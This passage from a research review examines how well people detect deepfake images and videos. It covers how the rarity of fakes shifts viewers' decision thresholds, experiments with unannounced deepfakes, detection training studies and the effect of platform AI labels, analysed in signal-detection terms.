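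The evidence on images and video only weakly supports the second prediction. People asked to look for fakes mistake many real items for fakes, but this could also happen because they are poor at telling the two apart and expect about half the items to be fake. Neither the face study nor the video study lowered the share of fakes to see whether suspicion grew. The main experiment on rare deepfakes did lower it, but viewers got feedback after every clip, a condition in which widening should not occur.

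The evidence for the first prediction is indirect. In the tasks most like judging a face or a clip, rarity had little effect on thresholds when people got no feedback. A viewer who has no idea how common fakes are may therefore not miss many more of them just because they are rare. Viewers who already assume that what they watch is real are most at risk of missing fakes.

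## Experiments with rare or unannounced deepfakes

The evidence on rare targets so far comes from studies using bags, X-rays, cells and road clips. Josephs and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with deepfakes, varying how many clips were fake and counting how many fakes people caught. Other researchers have studied viewers who did not know that a fake might appear.

### One fake in five

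Josephs and colleagues chose 300 real clips, each showing one person, and one deepfake of each clip from a 2019 collection of face-swap videos. They cut every clip to 12 seconds, removed the sound and cropped the picture to the face. They left out fakes with glaring faults, such as a moment when the original face showed through, and fakes that nobody could have told from the original.

US adults recruited online judged whether each clip was real or fake, with no time limit. They watched five sample deepfakes first, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. Of the 100 clips each person saw, 50 were fake in the baseline condition and 20 in the low-prevalence condition. Three other conditions kept the even split but made viewing harder by shortening the clips to two seconds, having viewers count odd digits that appeared on the video, or blurring the picture with heavy compression.

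Josephs and colleagues report 180 participants per condition, but their total of 913 people across ten groups and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply about 90.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (50% fake) | 73.3% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Low prevalence (20% fake) | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
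| Counting digits | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Poor video | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.7 | −0.08 |

(The paper prints a d' of 4.57 for poor video, which must be a misprint. The value in the table follows from that condition's hit and false alarm rates.)

Rarity lowered the hit rate more than any other condition did, raising the miss rate from 26.7% to 45.2%. Sensitivity fell only slightly, possibly by chance, but the threshold rose by 1.66 standard deviations of participants' scores. That is close to the average rise of 1.80 that Caruso and colleagues found across visual search experiments, so people seem to miss rare deepfakes in the laboratory much as they miss other rare targets.

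In the low-prevalence condition, the average viewer missed 9 of the 20 fakes and wrongly flagged 13 of the 80 real clips, for a total of 22 mistakes. The baseline viewers' threshold would have led to about 28, so raising the threshold reduced mistakes, although answering "real" every time would have led to only 20. At this sensitivity, the formula for the best threshold gives a rise of about 1.07, but viewers raised theirs by 0.49. The people searching for tools, letters and road hazards moved somewhat further towards their best thresholds.

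Short clips, distraction and poor video all lowered sensitivity, but only short clips also noticeably raised the threshold. The two-second limit was mild, because viewers in the baseline condition typically answered after 2.8 seconds. Josephs and colleagues note that these effects may add up. The researchers tested each handicap separately, but someone half-watching a compressed clip on a phone has several at once.

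### Below one in five

The 20% figure follows common practice in search experiments, but convincing deepfakes are probably much rarer in a whole feed. If the threshold keeps rising in proportion to the formula, and therefore with the logarithm of the odds, the hit rate would be about 45% at 11% fakes, the share in searches on risky subjects, and about 16% at 1%. These rough extrapolations are not supported by any measurement at those levels, and they assume that viewers know roughly how rare fakes are.

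The viewers in the experiment knew that fakes were rare because they received feedback on every trial. People browsing a feed seldom get feedback, so rarity alone may reduce their detection of fakes less than it did for these viewers.

The other conditions of the test made detection easier than it would be during ordinary browsing. Viewers had just seen five sample deepfakes, and their only task was to find more. The researchers had also removed the fakes that were impossible to detect, and the rest were made with 2019 technology. The 54.8% hit rate is therefore probably too high for a feed, even if the 18.5-point fall is too large.

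Josephs and colleagues also looked at the majority verdict on each video. It was right for about 84% of videos in the baseline condition and 82% in the low-prevalence condition, and the researchers suggest that platforms could rely on crowds where individuals fail. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they report only the verdicts' overall accuracy, and four-fifths of the clips in the low-prevalence condition were real. If the videos behind the 82% had the same mix, a crowd that called everything real would have scored 80%.

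A majority vote can also fail abruptly, because a drop from 55% to 45% in the share of viewers who flag a typical fake changes the verdict from right to wrong. If the extrapolation above is roughly correct, the verdict would change somewhere between 20% and 11% prevalence. A platform could avoid this by acting when, say, a quarter of viewers flag a clip.

### Viewers who got no warning

People in that experiment were looking for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people are not. They divided 1,080 UK adults into three groups, who all watched a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise to get used to his face and voice, then five more clips of him. One group saw only genuine clips. For the other two, the fourth clip was a deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. The researchers excluded anyone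 who had seen the deepfake before.

Two of the groups received no warning. The researchers asked them afterwards whether they had found anything out of the ordinary, and 32.9% of people who had seen the deepfake said yes, compared with 34.1% of people who had seen only genuine clips.

The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the deepfake is unlikely to have raised the share of people reporting something odd by more than about six points. About two-thirds of the control group noticed nothing odd. If one in ten such people had noticed the deepfake, the share would have risen by nearly seven points, so probably fewer than one in ten did. This assumes that few people found the genuine clip that the deepfake replaced odd.

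Some people did notice something. When they said which clip it was, they most often chose the second, which was genuine, but the deepfake was the next most common choice among those who had seen it. The question was also very broad. A third of the control group found something strange in five ordinary clips of a film star, and it is unclear from the answers how many of them suspected a fake.

Knowing about deepfakes made people more suspicious but no better at detecting them. About 36% had heard of deepfakes before the study, and they were 11.6 percentage points more likely than the others to report something odd, after adjusting for age and other characteristics. But this gap was not significantly larger among people who had seen a deepfake. In signal-detection terms, awareness seems to have lowered their threshold for suspicion without changing their sensitivity, though the experiment was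 not designed to measure either.

The third group was told what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Afterwards they picked out the clips they thought were fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake alone, while 45% chose more than one clip and so wrongly marked at least one genuine clip as fake.

The 21.6% is the share of people who judged all five clips correctly, a much harder standard than the hit rate, which counts only whether they chose the deepfake. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. The hit rate must be between 22%, if nobody who chose several clips included the deepfake, and 67%, if all of them did, because the remaining third chose a single wrong clip. Among people who chose just one clip, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice what guessing would give.

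Older people in this group did better, by about three points per decade of age. Confidence and familiarity with deepfakes made no detectable difference. The experiment used only one deepfake of one very famous face, so the figures would probably change with another clip.

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed American adults one version of an educational video about viruses, with a presenter nobody knew. Afterwards they asked, "Do you think the video has been digitally altered?" Across three studies, with data collected in 2023, 10–14% of people who saw the untouched recording answered yes and 36–43% said they did not know.

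In one of the studies, some people saw a version in which AI had generated both the face and the voice. Of these, 54% said yes, 28% didn't know and 18% said no, while 14% said yes to the genuine recording. Counting only "yes" as calling the video fake gives a d' of 1.18 and a c of 0.49, almost the same as for viewers in the low-prevalence condition of Josephs and colleagues. The resemblance is partly luck, but the answers show that people can be reluctant to call a video fake without any experience of how rare fakes are. They expressed this reluctance by answering "don't know". Among people who gave a definite answer, 75% were right about the deepfake and 23% were wrong about the real video, which implies a neutral threshold.

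The fake in this study was crude by current standards, with a small animated portrait pasted over the presenter's face. "Digitally altered" can also mean ordinary editing, which might explain some of the doubts about the real recording. In all three studies, people who thought the video was altered tended to find it less credible (correlations from −0.25 to −0.40), and that would include people who doubted a genuine recording.

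### Why people do not start checking

The people who saw the Tom Cruise deepfake without a warning had no reason to ask whether it was real. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed for lies between people, offers an explanation for why people don't ask. It holds that listeners normally assume what they hear is honest without considering the alternative, just as someone given directions by a stranger simply starts walking.

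A listener may stop assuming that a speaker is honest when the speaker has an obvious motive to lie, behaves oddly or contradicts something the listener already knows, or when a third party gives a warning. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and examines the evidence. The listener concludes that the speaker lied only if the evidence passes a second, higher threshold, and otherwise goes back to believing. Levine thinks it is sensible to believe by default, because most of what people tell each other is honest and nobody has time to check it all.

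Prevalence therefore matters in truth-default theory too, but at an earlier stage than in signal detection. A radiologist reading a mammogram always asks whether there is a cancer, and rarity affects how much evidence they need to say yes. A viewer in the truth-default state doesn't ask whether what they are seeing is fake. The overall hit rate is the chance that a fake makes the viewer wonder, multiplied by the chance that they then recognise it. If one fake in ten makes a viewer wonder, and the viewer recognises 55% of those, the hit rate is 5.5%. Raising recognition to 75% would increase it to only 7.5%, whereas getting the viewer to wonder twice as often would increase it to 11%.

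The analogy between synthetic video and lying is imperfect, because a synthetic video can be honest, such as an acknowledged reconstruction of an accident, and a genuine recording can have a false caption. Levine's triggers also mostly concern the speaker and the message, while a visual flaw in a clip is closer to a nervous tic. The experiment by Lewis and colleagues fits the theory but can't confirm it. Most people failed to identify the fake even after a warning, so some of those who weren't warned may well have looked carefully and seen nothing wrong.

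Eye movements give better evidence that people watch differently once they suspect a fake. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 40 adults watching five-second clips without identifiable people. Half the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the rest, each from a frame of a real clip and a text description. Participants first watched 20 clips naturally and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 others and said whether each was AI-generated.

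While looking for fakes, participants made longer eye movements and paused for less time on each spot when they watched AI clips. In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a nearby apparatus goes from one stick to two. People who were simply watching looked at the balloon and then at its remains on the table, while those looking for AI spent more of their time on the extra stick.

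People looked at real and AI clips in almost the same way, but their gaze differed depending on whether they judged a clip to be real. They fixated on more points in AI clips that they ended up calling real, as if they had kept searching for a flaw without finding one. Shi and colleagues conclude that knowing a video might be fake can turn watching into a search for anomalies.

Participants always did the natural viewing first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the difference between the tasks. Each comparison also covered five eye-movement measures, and some differences were only just significant. Still, the balloon clip clearly shows the mechanism, since a viewer who follows the event doesn't look where the flaw is.

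Some people question whether content is real without a researcher prompting them. Shi and colleagues mention users of X who ask the platform's chatbot whether a post is true, and a Reddit forum devoted to asking whether things are AI. These people probably ask because something in the clip, its subject or its comments looked wrong, so the fakes they are most likely to miss are plausible ones.

### How well people can tell in 2026

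When viewers do look for fakes, their success depends on how different the fakes still appear from real media. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, review earlier experiments and find accuracy between 58% and 89% for deepfake videos, but often no better than chance for still images of faces. The range for video is wide because some fakes are far easier to detect than others. In one experiment they describe, people detected 71% of the "easy" deepfakes and 25% of the "very difficult" ones.

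In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, participants were 66.4% accurate on clips from Veo 3.1, a model released in October 2025. They misjudged roughly a third of the real clips and a third of the generated ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.85. They were more accurate on clips of physical demonstrations (70.8%) than on professional footage of nature, food and sport (62%). Of the 40 participants, 36 scored above 50%.

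In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. If these figures are the share of all answers that were right, and people leaned neither towards "real" nor towards "fake", sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.1 to 0.2. If they are hit rates (the share of fakes called fake), sensitivity also depends on how often people call real photographs fake.

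Other image tests produce similar or higher figures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed a Microsoft online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Canadian institute Mila, cites a study and the institute's own test in which people detected only half of the fake images from modern models.

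| Material | Accuracy | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap videos from 2019 (Josephs and colleagues) | 73% | 1.3 |
| Veo 3.1 clips (Shi and colleagues) | 66% | 0.85 |
| Mixed AI video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 60% | 0.5 |
| Early Midjourney images (Das) | 71% | 1.1 |
| Images in the Microsoft quiz (Roca and colleagues) | 62% | 0.6 |
| Images from models released since 2025 (Das) | 54% | 0.2 |

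The d' values for images are rougher than those for video because they assume that the figures are overall accuracy and that people did not lean towards answering "real" or "fake". The tests also used different pictures and people, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between early and recent images in the Epoch AI data is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Fake video seems to lag behind fake images, perhaps because objects have to behave properly over time as well as look right in a single frame. In the Veo clips, one ball changed colour while another rolled past it. Nothing suggests that viewers' advantage with video will last, since video generators are improving too.

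### What low sensitivity does to the effect of rarity

As fakes become harder to see, a higher threshold for calling something fake does a different kind of harm. Suppose one viewer has a d' of 1.3, about right for the 2019 face swaps, and another has a d' of 0.2, about right for recent images. Both start with a neutral threshold, and rarity raises it by 0.5, as in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues.

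| | d' = 1.3, neutral | d' = 1.3, raised by 0.5 | d' = 0.2, neutral | d' = 0.2, raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 74% | 56% | 54% | 34% |
| False alarm rate | 26% | 13% | 46% | 27% |
| Hits minus false alarms | 48 points | 43 points | 8 points | 7 points |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 2.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Both viewers lose nearly 20 points of their hit rate, so a study that counted only misses would find about the same effect for each. But the viewer with a d' of 0.2 loses mostly lucky guesses, because that viewer starts out calling 46% of real images fake and nearly all of the hits come from the same willingness to say "fake". Becoming stricter makes this viewer guess "fake" less often but hardly changes the chance that a "fake" verdict is correct, which stays near 1% when 1% of images are fake.

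Lewis and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simple model of a viewer who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the viewer does no better than chance on both real and fake videos, a video they judge to be fake is only as likely to be fake as they thought before watching it.

It is unclear how far people raise their thresholds when they can barely tell real from fake. A viewer following the formula with a d' of 0.2 would almost never say "fake", even at 20% prevalence. A viewer might instead follow a simpler rule and say "fake" about as often as they think fakes occur. At 20% prevalence, that viewer would catch about 25% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 19% of the real images. At 1% prevalence, they would catch fewer than 2% of the fakes. Under either rule, the hit rate could fall from 54% in a quiz to almost nothing when fakes are rare.

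Rarity makes people miss convincing fakes more than obvious ones. In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, viewers' threshold for calling a clip fake was about 0.6 standard deviations of suspicion above the average real clip when half the clips were fake, and about 1.0 above it when a fifth were. That change would lower the hit rate only from 99% to 98% for a glaring fake, three standard deviations more suspicious than the average real clip. The hit rate would fall from 66% to 50% for a middling fake, one standard deviation more suspicious, and from 28% to 16% for a perfect fake, which looks exactly like a real clip and so would be flagged only as often as one. The experiment supports the estimate for glaring fakes, since when software exaggerated the flaws, viewers caught 95% of the fakes whether half or a fifth of the clips were fake.

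Rarity therefore matters most for fakes with a visible but modest flaw. Viewers could catch these fakes but miss them because the flaw is not strong enough to overcome their assumption that the clip is real. Closer inspection or a lower threshold for judging a clip fake would not reveal a perfect fake.

Blaming rarity for every miss in a feed is risky. If a study finds that people miss 95% of AI images while scrolling, and the same people identify only 54% of them in a balanced quiz, much of the failure would persist however common the fakes were. Researchers would need the false alarm rate from both settings to separate the effect of rarity from poor detection ability.

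When sensitivity is low, viewers' judgments also depend more on what they believed before looking. With a d' of 1.3, the impression that a typical fake makes is 2.3 times as likely to come from a fake as from a real clip. With a d' of 0.2, it is only 1.02 times as likely. If a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that an image is fake, looking at a typical recent fake leaves that estimate at about 1%. A viewer who knows that the account posting it has published fakes before may start at 50% and stay at about 50%. If these two viewers disagree about the image, it is almost entirely because of what they knew about its source.

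## Training people to spot rare fakes

Training can raise the share of fakes that people catch in two ways. People may learn to see new differences between fake and real clips, which raises their sensitivity (d'). Or they may only become more willing to call a clip fake, which lowers their decision threshold (c). Either change looks like progress in most training studies, because about half the test items are fake, but the two changes have very different consequences when fakes are rare.

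### Better sensitivity or a lower threshold

Suppose a viewer with a d' of 1.0 and a c of 0.5 watches 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake (5%). By the earlier formulas, the z-score of the hit rate is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the viewer catches half the fakes. The z-score of the false alarm rate is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, so the viewer wrongly flags about 16% of the real clips. The table shows what happens if training raises d' to 1.5 without changing c, or lowers c to 0 without changing d'.

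| Per 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake | Before training | d' rises to 1.5 | c falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Real clips flagged | 151 | 100 | 293 |
| Precision | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 88% | 69% |
| Accuracy if half the clips were fake | 67% | 75% | 69% |

The viewer catches more fakes with a lower threshold than with higher sensitivity, so a study that reported only hit rates would rank the lower threshold first. But with the lower threshold, the viewer also flags 142 more real clips than before, about 15 for every extra fake caught. Accuracy falls from 82% to 69% in the set with 5% fakes. A test with half fakes would not show this drop, because accuracy there rises slightly, from 67% to 69%.

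### Short lessons about visual flaws

The simplest kind of training shows people typical flaws in synthetic media. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson on portraits from the face generator StyleGAN3. Participants saw six generated faces, each with a flaw pointed out, such as a "middle tooth". They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the first six again. Afterwards they judged a mix of 80 real and 80 new generated faces, one at a time. Other people took the same test without the lesson. Some participants in each group were super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of face recognition.

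Super-recognisers caught 41% of the generated faces without the lesson and 64% with it, and their d' was 0.02 and 0.74 respectively. Typical viewers caught 31% without it and 51% with it, and their d' was −0.49 and −0.07. A negative d' means that people called real faces fake more often than they called generated faces fake, so the lesson only brought typical viewers from worse than chance to about chance.

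In both groups c also fell, from just over 0.3 to about 0, but the share of real faces wrongly flagged was about the same as without training. It was 37% for trained super-recognisers and 49% for trained typical viewers, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The value of c can fall while the threshold stays in place because researchers measure it from the midpoint between the two bell curves. If generated faces start to look stranger to someone while real faces look the same as before, the fakes' curve moves further from the real faces' curve, the midpoint moves half as far, and c falls. For super-recognisers, the rise in d' alone would lower c by 0.36, close to the actual fall of 0.34. The false alarm rate is therefore a safer guide than c to whether training has made people more suspicious.

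Gray and colleagues confirmed the gain in sensitivity with pairs of faces, one real and one generated, where a general readiness to say "fake" can't help. Super-recognisers picked the generated face 54% of the time without the lesson and 64% with it, while typical viewers picked it 42% and 48% of the time. But the trained and untrained participants were different people, and in the single-face test 27 untrained super-recognisers failed the attention checks, compared with 7 trained ones, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. Trained typical viewers also took 3.0 seconds per face, compared with 1.6 seconds for untrained ones, and people scrolling through a feed may not spend that extra time.

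A longer lesson made people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 16 faces, half of them generated. Then 95 of the participants learned to check a face region by region for flaws in skin, symmetry, glasses and earrings, while the other 89 could take a coffee break. All of them then judged 16 new faces. The trained group's accuracy rose from 57% to 79% on generated faces but fell from 78% to 63% on real ones. The other group's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of face.

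The trained group's overall accuracy rose by 3.7 points, to 71%. If only 5% of the faces were fake, the same changes in judgment would lower accuracy from 77% to 64%. Out of 1,000 faces, the group would catch 40 of the 50 fakes instead of 28, but would wrongly flag 350 real faces instead of 210. The lesson did make people better at telling fakes from real faces, since d' rose from about 0.94 to 1.15. Nearly all of the improvement was on faces from one older type of generator, of which the group caught 25% before the lesson and 63% after it. People already caught 89% of the faces from the other generator.

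The format of a lesson also seems to matter. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 people in the United States. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. People without a lesson caught 61% of the fakes. Written tips about common flaws raised this to 69%, and the same tips with example images raised it to 74%. A game of finding the flaw, an explanation of how image generators work, and ten practice images with feedback made no significant difference.

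Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. The evidence for this is weak, because each person judged only five real images. People who saw the illustrated tips were right about 80% of them, compared with 84% for people without a lesson. The interval for that difference runs from 1.3 points better to 9.2 points worse. In a set of 1,000 images with 50 fakes, the average result implies that people who saw the tips would catch about 6 more fakes than people without a lesson, but would also flag 38 more real images. At the worst end of the interval, they would flag 88 more real images than people without a lesson.

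Tips have helped people less with video. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, gave about half of 391 people a list of strategies from the MIT Media Lab, then showed everyone ten real videos and ten deepfakes. People who had read the list said they paid more attention to skin texture and facial movement, while the others relied more on intuition and body language. Both groups averaged about 61% accuracy.

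The threshold may still have changed despite that result. With a d' of 0.56, a viewer scores between 60% and 61% in a half-fake test whether c is 0.3 or −0.3, but wrongly flags 28% of real clips at 0.3 and 51% at −0.3. Holmes and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor a cash reward improved detection, which they take as a sign that people lack the skill rather than the motivation.

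### Learning from many examples

The largest gain in sensitivity came from repeated practice on about 100 labelled faces. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (*PNAS*, 2026), Dawel, George and colleagues started from the observation that generated faces look unusually average. People rate them as more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real faces, and as less distinctive, memorable and expressive. But people tend to suspect odd-looking faces, which are more often real.

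The 45 participants rated these faces on the six qualities. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that they completed six blocks of 96 ratings. Each face was labelled as real or generated, but nobody told participants how the qualities differed between the two. In one test with new faces, participants had to find the generated face among three. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%.

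One of the three faces was always fake, so a lower threshold for calling faces fake could not have raised scores. Assuming people chose the face that looked most generated, d' rose from about 0.2 to 1.65 after training. Every participant improved, and a control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. Canadian researchers obtained equally strong results. This is the best evidence that training can improve sensitivity, but the three-face test doesn't measure how readily people would call a single face fake. With a d' of 1.65 and a neutral threshold, they would catch about 40 of the 50 fakes in a set of 1,000 faces and also flag about 195 real ones.

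Feedback on videos has produced smaller gains. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound, half of them deepfakes, and told them after each answer whether the video was real. The participants then judged the same videos again in a new order. They missed 49% of the fakes the first time and 39% the second. With 40 videos from another collection, the miss rate fell from 53% to 39%. False alarms barely changed, going from 24% to 25% for the first collection and from 28% to 25% for the second.

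Calculated from these average rates, d' rose from 0.72 to 0.95 and from 0.51 to 0.96. But the participants had already learned the answer to every video, so some of the gain must come from memory. Memory alone would also have reduced false alarms, so perhaps people remembered the fakes better than the real videos, or remembered some labels and also became more willing to say "fake". About a fifth of the answers that were right the first time were wrong the second time.

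There is little sign that the skill carried over to new videos. After judging the first collection twice, participants caught 47% of the fakes in the second, compared with 51% at the start. The second collection may have been harder, and Hashmi and colleagues say they did not test whether people could detect deepfakes in unfamiliar videos.

The table compares the training studies that reported both hits and false alarms. The last column shows an estimate of how often a "fake" call would be right if people judged the same way when 5% of the items were fake.

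| Training | Fakes in the test | d' | c | Precision at 5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute lesson, super-recognisers (Gray and colleagues) | 50% | 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.32 to −0.02 | 6% to 8% |
| Five-minute lesson, typical viewers (Gray and colleagues) | 50% | −0.49 to −0.07 | 0.34 to 0.00 | 3% to 5% |
| Region-by-region lesson (Rehman and colleagues) | 50% | 0.94 to 1.15 | 0.30 to −0.24 | 12% to 10% |
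| Illustrated tips (Geissler and colleagues) | 67% | 1.28 to 1.49 | 0.35 to 0.09 | 17% to 16% |
| Repeated videos, first collection (Hashmi and colleagues) | 50% | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.33 to 0.19 | 10% to 11% |
| Repeated videos, second collection (Hashmi and colleagues) | 50% | 0.51 to 0.96 | 0.34 to 0.19 | 8% to 11% |

The d' and c values in the last four rows come from average rates and are rougher than those Gray and colleagues calculated for each person. The precision figures for the five-minute lesson are based on the assumption that it left false alarms unchanged. Differences between rows partly reflect how hard the fakes were, so only the change within a row is evidence about training. Sensitivity rose in every study, but for two of the lessons precision stayed level or fell because people also flagged more real items.

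### Whether the gains last

Few researchers have retested people after a delay. Geissler and colleagues retested 764 people two weeks later with new images. Those who had seen illustrated tips caught 68% of the fakes, compared with 64% for people without a lesson. The advantage had shrunk from 13 points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Gray and colleagues tested people only straight after the lesson, but they cite another training procedure for generated faces whose effect lasted at least 20 days. Dawel and colleagues do not yet know how long the effect of their training lasts.

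Lessons may also go out of date. Gray and colleagues point to studies of morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one identity document. Teaching people to look for blurred hair and jawlines helped when the images had those flaws. Once researchers had removed the obvious flaws, teaching subtler signs such as smooth skin did not help. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel adds that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws, so viewers would seldom see examples like those they had trained on.

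Training on overall impressions may stay useful longer, because a generator that learns from thousands of faces tends to produce average-looking ones. But Dawel and colleagues used only StyleGAN3 faces, so they have no evidence yet for other generators. The cue is also limited to single portraits, and nobody has shown that anything similar works for a generated video of a flood.

### Bursts of common targets

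In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study baggage screening, tried to change people's threshold for reporting a target. Volunteers searched for rare targets without feedback, with occasional short bursts in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. The volunteers kept a lower threshold when targets became rare again, so they found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Earlier experiments in the same series had failed to get volunteers to adopt a better threshold.

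The 2013 test with newly trained airport officers followed the same plan, and the officers kept a lower threshold in the final set, when threats were scarce again. The burst came just before that set, so the result can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day's shift.

For synthetic media, a burst could be a short quiz, taken before browsing, in which half the clips are fake. It would suit people who work in shifts better than people who open an app many times a day. It would also lead people to catch more fakes but flag many more real clips, much as in the right-hand column of the first table. That tradeoff makes sense at an airport, where a second look at a bag takes a minute and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people.

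In 2012 Schwark, Sandry and colleagues got a similar result with false feedback. They reasoned that searchers try to keep their misses and false alarms about equal in number, which raises their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. So they misled some volunteers into thinking they had missed more targets than they had. These volunteers lowered their threshold, found more targets and raised more false alarms.

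Copying this method for deepfakes would mean telling viewers that some genuine clips were fake. That would lower their threshold for calling a clip fake, but it would also mislead them about what real footage looks like. Telling them only about the fakes they actually missed would be honest, but drivers who got such feedback in the road-hazard study still became less willing to report hazards when hazards were rare.

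### What half-fake practice teaches about prevalence

People learn from practice clips both what fakes look like and how common they are. Someone who practises with feedback on sets that are half fake and half real learns to expect half of all clips to be fake. That expectation is wrong for almost any feed, and it could play out in two ways.

Trained people's expectation of seeing fakes could fade as they scroll past hundreds of clips that look fine. If the people Rehman and colleagues trained kept their higher d' of 1.15 but their threshold returned to its level before training, they would catch 61% of fakes, compared with 79% just after training and 57% before it. Their false alarm rate would also fall, from 37% just after training to 19%.

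The expectation could also persist, since people browsing rarely find out when they have wrongly doubted a real clip. In Wolfe's study of skin lesions, people who had learned a threshold with feedback still used it in sessions days later. Trained viewers might therefore keep flagging a third or more of the real clips they see.

The training studies can't distinguish between these outcomes, because they all tested people on sets in which a third to two-thirds of the items were fake. Geissler and colleagues again used ten fakes among 15 images in their follow-up. Rehman and colleagues list tests with other proportions of fakes as future work.

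The missing experiment would train people on sets with many fakes, then test them days later on new clips with few fakes and no feedback. An untrained group would take the same test, and a third group could train on sets with few fakes, to separate improved skill from a greater expectation of fakes. Each participant would judge 200 test clips, ten of them (5%) fake. If scores varied between people as much as in the study by Geissler and colleagues, groups of 200 would be large enough to detect a difference of about six points in the hit rate. Some of the fakes in the test should come from a generator not used in training.

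If trained viewers caught more fakes than untrained viewers with no more false alarms, they would have kept an improved ability to tell fakes from real media. If both rates were higher, the training would mainly have left them more suspicious. If neither rate differed from the untrained group's, the training's effect would have worn off.

### What suspicion of real clips costs

One measure of a lesson's drawbacks is how many extra real items people flag for each extra fake they catch. At 5% prevalence, this ratio is about 13 for the lesson by Rehman and colleagues and 6 for the illustrated tips, but close to zero for the super-recognisers after their five-minute lesson. A lesson with a ratio of 13 is worthwhile only if missing a fake does at least 13 times as much harm as doubting a real clip. The ratio rises as fakes become rarer. At 1% prevalence, the same changes in detection and false-alarm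 rates would give Rehman and colleagues' lesson a ratio of about 66.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the viewer does next. A viewer who dismisses a real dance video loses nothing, but one who dismisses a real video of a flood in their own town may stay in danger. Checking every doubtful clip would avoid this but takes time. For the viewer in the first table, the lower threshold adds about 142 false alarms per 1,000 clips. If this viewer watched 332 videos a day, as the TikTok users in the earlier viewing study did, they would have nearly 50 more real clips to check every day.

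Overconfidence adds to the problem. In the study by Hashmi and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 78% for the first collection but were right 66% of the time. People who are sure of their judgment have less reason to look for other evidence before telling friends that a real video is fake. Training can help, since participants in the *PNAS* study judged their own accuracy better afterwards. But the practice images with feedback that Geissler and colleagues tested seemed to raise confidence without improving accuracy, though the rise, from 68 to 74 on a 100-point scale, was not statistically significant.

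Geissler and colleagues also asked people whether they would share each image. Three of the lessons, including the illustrated tips, made people less willing to share the fakes they had recognised, and no lesson significantly reduced sharing of real images. The reduction in sharing fakes had disappeared after two weeks. Testing sharing is useful because it measures the harm that a missed fake does to other people. It also suggests teaching people to check where a clip came from before they share it. This habit would take less effort, because most people share only a small part of what they watch and so would have far fewer real clips to check.

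## What labels and warnings do to unlabelled fakes

A platform can label fakes instead of training viewers to find flaws. However rare fakes are, a viewer who sees and believes an "AI-generated" label above a video of a burning oil depot doesn't need to notice anything odd about the smoke.

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. People can learn how common fakes are from the labels, much as volunteers in search experiments learn from feedback. They may also assume that a post without a label is real, which would be safe only if platforms labelled nearly every fake.

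### What a missing label is worth

In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 11% of the posts found with risk keywords were deepfakes, and platforms had labelled a third of them. Out of 1,000 such posts, 110 would be deepfakes, 37 of them labelled. The other 73 would be among the 963 posts without a label, so about 7.6% of unlabelled posts would still be deepfakes. Viewers who take "no label" to mean "real" expect none. With p for the prevalence of fakes and r for the share of them that platforms label:

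share of fakes among unlabelled posts = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is real, since it lowers the odds that the post is fake by only a third. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, likewise conclude from the audit that a missing label does not prove a post is free of AI. Platforms would need to label about 92% of the deepfakes to bring the 7.6% down to 1%.

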